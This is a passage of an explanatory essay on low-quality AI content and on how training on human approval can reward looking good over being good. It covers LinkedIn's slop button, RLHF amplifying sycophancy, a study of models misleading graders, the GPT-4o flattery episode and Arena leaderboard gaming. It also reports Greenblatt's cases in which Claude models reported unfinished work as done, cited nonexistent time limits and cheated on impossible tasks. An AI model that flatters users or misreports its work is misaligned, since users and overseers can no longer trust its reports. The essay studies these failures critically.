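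Zhang and Zhang identify three failures in the resulting market. Producers do not bear the harm that bad content does to users and to trust. Platforms may promote too much of it because it attracts attention. And users check too little, because part of the benefit goes to other people, for whom the signs of quality become more reliable. Chris Rudge's checking of the Deloitte report, for example, helped anyone who might have relied on the report. The model leads to what Zhang and Zhang call a paradox of AI progress, in which cheaper AI makes society worse off.

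That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, low-quality content is harmful by definition, so more of it is bad even if people enjoy it. Reimers and Waldfogel assumed nearly the opposite about books, that every extra title adds something, and found that AI made readers better off. Neither result settles whether AI content does more good than harm. The model's assumption that AI can only assist with high-quality work, not produce it alone, also looks weaker now that experts have rated AI output as good as a professional's on most of OpenAI's tasks.

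The platform in the model has no reason to remove anything. In its profit formula, removing content costs money and reduces advertising revenue, and bad content never drives users away. A real platform may lose users who are tired of slop, and several platforms have recently acted as if they feared this.

### LinkedIn's slop button

On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a button that lets users report a post because it "seems like AI slop". Hari Srinivasan, its chief product officer, said that slop is hard to define and that the reports would help LinkedIn adjust the models behind its feed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*. LinkedIn was also replacing its "enhance your post" tool with one that corrects a text without changing the writer's voice. The company is targeting generic content. It wants to leave room for people who use AI to express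 their own ideas, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*.

More than a million people clicked LinkedIn's AI slop button in its first two weeks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports Srinivasan's statement that members' views of what LinkedIn classified as slop had fallen 40% in a few weeks. A million is fewer than one in a thousand of the site's 1.3 billion registered users, and the people who clicked may be unusually hostile to AI or just unusually active.

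The 40% fall in views of slop is hard to interpret because LinkedIn decides what counts as slop and was using the reports to revise its definition. A narrower definition would lower the count even if the feed stayed the same. LinkedIn was also strengthening its detection of automated accounts at the time, so even if views of slop did fall, the button may not have caused the whole drop. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* describes the writer's feed as still full of slop.

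*Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Pangram classified about 40% of long LinkedIn posts as entirely AI-generated in July, but that LinkedIn disputes detection firms' estimates. Even an accurate detector would only measure how much of the text came from AI, not how much of it was worth reading.

Other platforms have made different choices. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, but exempted videos that people had edited with Snapchat's own AI tools. In the same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company's new image and video generators would make its services more useful and engaging. If both companies know their users, they may differ because Snapchat's audience is more interested in seeing real people, though each company also has its own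 products to protect.

Reporting lets many users benefit from one person's judgement, which partly solves the problem that Zhang and Zhang describe. But people can only report what they notice. They will report a post full of familiar AI phrases, but they may not notice invented statistics in a well-written one. If LinkedIn demotes whatever people report, authors can recover their audience by removing the AI phrases, even if they leave the invented statistics in.

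To check whether the reports made posts more accurate or informative, and not just more polished, LinkedIn could have specialists rate random samples from before and after the change without knowing which were which. It could also apply the reports to only some users' feeds and compare the posts in the two groups.

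## Does training on user approval make AI look better than it is?

LinkedIn uses its members' reports to decide which posts people see. AI developers use people's judgements earlier, to train the model that writes the text. If those people miss some of the faults in an answer, this preference training could teach the model to hide faults as well as avoid them.

### How preference training works

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Next, it gives the model prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users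 like it.

People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points ahead wins 88%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, so if raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher. It learns the same gap whether they chose A for its accuracy or for its tidy headings.

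The developer then trains the original model to get high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(*βr*), where *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the procedure.)

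Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 55% of the time. The flattering answers then score ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points higher. If *β* is 10, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(10 × 0.2) = e², or about 7.4, and the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 65%. If raters had preferred frank answers by the same margin, the share would have fallen to about 3%.

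### Picking the answer that looks best

Developers can also use the scores without retraining the model, by having it write several answers and giving the user the one with the highest score. With this method, they can easily work out how much of an improvement is real.

Suppose raters score each answer by adding half its quality to its appearance. Quality and appearance each have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, so a well-presented answer is no more likely to be right. The score has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.766 standard deviations, or 1.97 points, above the mean. An answer that scores one point higher is on average 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 higher in quality and 1/1.25 = 0.8 higher in appearance. The chosen answer is therefore on average 0.79 standard deviations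 above the mean in quality and 1.58 above it in appearance.

| Answers to choose from | Rise in quality | Rise in appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

Selection improves the quality of the answers, but it improves their appearance twice as fast. Raters also give appearance twice as much weight as quality, so only a fifth of the rise in score comes from quality. A developer who used ratings to measure progress would mostly be measuring improvements in appearance.

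Selection can even lower quality if what makes an answer look better also makes it worse. An invented statistic, for example, may look better than an admission that nobody has measured something. If the correlation between quality and appearance were −0.7 instead of zero, the best-scoring of 16 answers would be about 0.48 standard deviations below average in quality. In this example, selection reduces quality once the correlation drops below −0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training on a score makes a trait more common only if the original model's answers with that trait tend to score higher, when the very highest scores are given extra weight.

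### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from a public leaderboard. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

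Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
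|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, leaderboard reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but it made the story model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. It also made the programs harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

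Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the story task did not receive the story, so they could not measure whether an answer was correct. The model answering the questions received only the beginning of the story, which was not enough to find the answer in about 87% of cases, so training could not teach it to answer correctly.

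Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the leaderboard reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full story, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. They found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people.

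The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of what happens in a well-run training process. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and their experiment suggests that this incentive matters most when the grader cannot check the answer. The same kind of training made the model much more accurate when the grader could check, but taught it very little otherwise.

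### Flattery

People who ask for advice about their own lives are in a poor position to judge it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy, the researchers' term for excessive agreement or flattery, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

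In a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Some got a model set up to endorse their actions, and others got a franker one. Afterwards, compared with the others, those with the flattering model rated themselves as about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

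Nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts, so some of the flattered participants may have been in the right. They also never saw the franker answers. Someone who saw both might prefer the frank one, or might knowingly choose comfort, which would be a matter of taste. But a developer who collected only the participants' ratings would have reason to train for flattery, and even a small difference in ratings can have a large effect after training.

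In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and released it. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let experts' concerns block a release even when users' ratings are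 good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that flattery is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. Users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture but does not prove it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

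Even without that link, reward models sometimes score agreement higher than correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring answers made the model agree with the error more often on those prompts and less often on the rest, which were the majority.

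One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, where 55% of raters prefer flattery, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

### What leaderboard voters reward

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry formula. Companies advertise their models' ranks, which gives them a reason to build models that please voters.

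Long answers with plenty of formatting tend to win votes. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, began to adjust for this by adding a term for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B + *γz*))).

Here *z* is how much longer or more heavily formatted answer A is than answer B, and *γ* is how much that sways voters, estimated from the votes. In practice, the adjustment has separate terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. With this adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and positive tone.

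This kind of adjustment can only correct for features that someone has thought to count, so an answer can still win votes by sounding confident. The adjustment may also discount some real quality, because a list can make instructions easier to follow and a longer answer may include something the user needed.

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 took second place on the LMArena leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the model Meta released publicly lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked version. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's explanation that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena's operators said that Meta had labelled it experimental but should have made the customization clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's contests, added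 the public version to the site and changed their rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised companies for privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. This inflates scores even if the versions are identical. If each score has a random error of 10 points, the best score from 16 identical versions will be about 18 points too high on average.

Under the rules described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026, Arena still lets companies test several versions of a model anonymously. But a model scored before release must be identical to the one released to the public, and its score stays provisional until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes remove the luck from the winning version's score, but the company has still picked the version voters like best, which may not be its most accurate one.

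Arena has kept correcting for biases and has begun to rely on more than votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena adjusted for voters' tendency, in one type of contest, to favour the answer on the left. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. In October it added an agent reliability index covering unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". Downloading a file is better evidence of approval than a vote, because the user presumably means to use the file, but the user may still not know whether its contents are right.

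### Models that oversell unfinished work

Developers also train models on long tasks, such as writing a program or running an experiment, where the grader judges the finished work and the model's report on it. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that this training has taught models to exaggerate what they have done. In his experience, they were improving faster at making work look useful than at making it useful.

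For example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change a program so it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it answered that it had not.

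In another case, a script for setting up computers produced errors, but the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt tried requiring the model to confirm that it had finished everything on a checklist before stopping. It sometimes confirmed this even though it hadn't finished, or cited nonexistent time limits to justify stopping early.

He suspects that weak grading is the main cause. When a grader cannot easily tell a finished job from an unfinished one, leaving out a difficult part may score higher than trying it and failing visibly. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of getting the part right, and the grader has a 30% chance of noticing if it is missing. If the grader gives full marks unless it finds a fault, the model gets full marks 60% of the time when it attempts the part and 70% of the time when it silently omits it, so training would reinforce the omission.

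This would also explain why Greenblatt sees the problem mostly on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. A better model that could get the same part right 90% of the time would do better to attempt it. But its users would probably start giving it harder tasks, and the incentive would return. If the grader in this example instead rewarded honesty by giving 75% of the marks for admitting that a part was missing, the model would learn to be honest, but also not to attempt the part.

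Greenblatt calls the resulting tendency apparent-success-seeking. He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, along with something like motivated reasoning. The term does not imply that a model has a secret plan.

His account rests mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and he did not count how often they oversold their work. He gives them unusually hard tasks and often leaves groups of agents to work unsupervised for long periods, so he expects people doing ordinary programming to see less overselling. People told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold less but was worse at loosely specified work. He saw Opus 4.6 leave fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5 but cheat more, perhaps because he was giving it harder tasks by then.

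Others have had similar experiences. One user who replied to Greenblatt said that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then said the failed test was an old problem. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude's help, found that Claude had left out part of the uncertainty in a plot and smoothed the curve to make it look nice.

An employee of an AI company accepted most of Greenblatt's specific claims but replied that he should have given more weight to what models do not do. The employee argued that they do not scheme against their developers or pursue harmful goals across many situations, and that they usually admit their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they usually admit mistakes but was less sure that they never take steps to cover them up. The employee's point matters for judging whether AI might turn against people, but it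 is less reassuring for users who don't know there is a mistake to ask about.

### Forecasts and newer models

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or would at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated by then. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought something similar would very likely persist on work that is very difficult to check, where human experts often disagree.

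He expects commercial incentives to fix the faults that are easiest to notice but doubts they will fix the rest. The profit model in the previous section predicts the same outcome.

The evidence from later models is mixed. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after the post, improved on many of these behaviours. It described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model yet on nearly every measure it had. But Greenblatt notes that when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks and told it not to cheat, it cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models.

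In a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt said that models were improving but his criticisms were still true "to a significant extent". He thought OpenAI's own figures showed more of several kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Both companies have released newer models since then. Arena's new index may better show how often agents falsely claim to have finished work.

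Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that this is a lack of ability, and that a teenager in a job that is too hard might also pretend to know what they are doing. Greenblatt replied that a well-aligned model would say it was struggling. Both could be partly right. More ability would remove the need to pretend on any given task, but only a change in what graders reward would make a model more likely to admit that it had failed.

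### Slopolis and safety research

AI companies plan to use AI for much of their research into making AI safe, and Greenblatt worries that the results will look better than they are. In the scenario he calls "Slopolis", very capable models do poor work that looks good in fields where results are hard to check, and they may not be aware that it is poor.

Safety research would suffer more than research into making AI more capable, because it is often harder to grade. An engineer can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but it is much harder to judge an argument that a future model will be safe. Companies could therefore make rapid progress on capability without realising how far their safety research had fallen behind.

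On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described how the problem could get worse with each generation of models. Careless AI researchers would build models that are also careless and are better at covering up problems. People would see signs that something was wrong but continue because their competitors were moving quickly. He also described a better outcome, in which models become reliable enough to make their successors even more reliable.

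Researchers can make some safety work easier to check by planting a fault in a model and testing whether a method finds it. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had been almost perfect at detecting when a model with a planted fault was writing bad code. It did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs from their own preference-trained model. Their training set-up had problems, but the result gives reason to doubt that a method that finds planted faults will also find natural ones.

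Slopolis is a forecast based on one researcher's experience, and Greenblatt thinks people could probably notice it happening. The forecast depends on hard-to-check work staying hard to grade. Safety research could improve along with everything else if the habits models learn on checkable tasks, such as testing their own work, carry over to other tasks.

### Better graders

The table compares remedies using the selection example. Every row assumes that a developer picks the best of 16 answers, but what the grader rewards differs from row to row.

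| Grader | Score | Rise in quality | Rise in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rater | 0.5*q* + *b* | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Expert who is still swayed by appearance | *q* + 0.5*b* | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Expert who ignores appearance but makes large random errors | *q* + 2*e* | 0.79 | 0 |
| Perfect check | *q* | 1.77 | 0 |

In the third row, *e* is a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the expert so unreliable that quality rises no more than it does with ordinary raters. But a model cannot learn to exploit random errors, whereas it can learn to produce whatever appeals to most raters. Disagreement among experts is therefore a smaller problem than a shared bias. Developers can average out disagreement by asking more experts, but they might all have the same weakness for a confident tone.

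Experts cost more, but developers need fewer judgements from them. A perfect grader picking the best of three answers would raise quality by 0.85 standard deviations, more than ordinary raters do when picking from 16. Experts are most useful when they can look things up, run the code or take as long as they need, and less useful on questions that nobody in their field can settle.

Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or verifying a proof, are easy to run, and persuasive wording doesn't affect their results. But training on them rewards only what they measure. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the AI code that had passed its tests, so a developer who trained on those tests alone would have rewarded some unusable code. A second AI can grade work that no test covers, but it may overlook problems that the first AI plays down in a confident report.

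Some work is easier to grade after a delay. Six months after adopting a strategy, a company may know which of the strategy's predictions came true. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction relies on the same idea. It should work for experience goods, such as recipes, which users can judge once they have tried them, but not for credence goods, such as much legal advice, which users can't reliably judge even afterward. Greenblatt also warns that training on delayed results might teach a model to hide its failures for longer.

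### Removing the tics

The easiest fault for a developer to remove is often the one that annoys people most. Suppose a developer lowered the score of every answer that contains a tic such as "it's not A, it's B". In the selection example, this would improve *b* and leave *q* unchanged, so the new answers would win more votes and look like progress.

To test whether the substance had improved, a developer could reduce the old and new models' answers to plain lists of claims and ask specialists to check them without knowing which model each list came from. If the specialists found as many errors in the new lists as in the old ones, the developer would have improved only the style.

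Style is part of the substance of fiction, so removing clichés by fine-tuning on acclaimed authors' books probably made the stories better.
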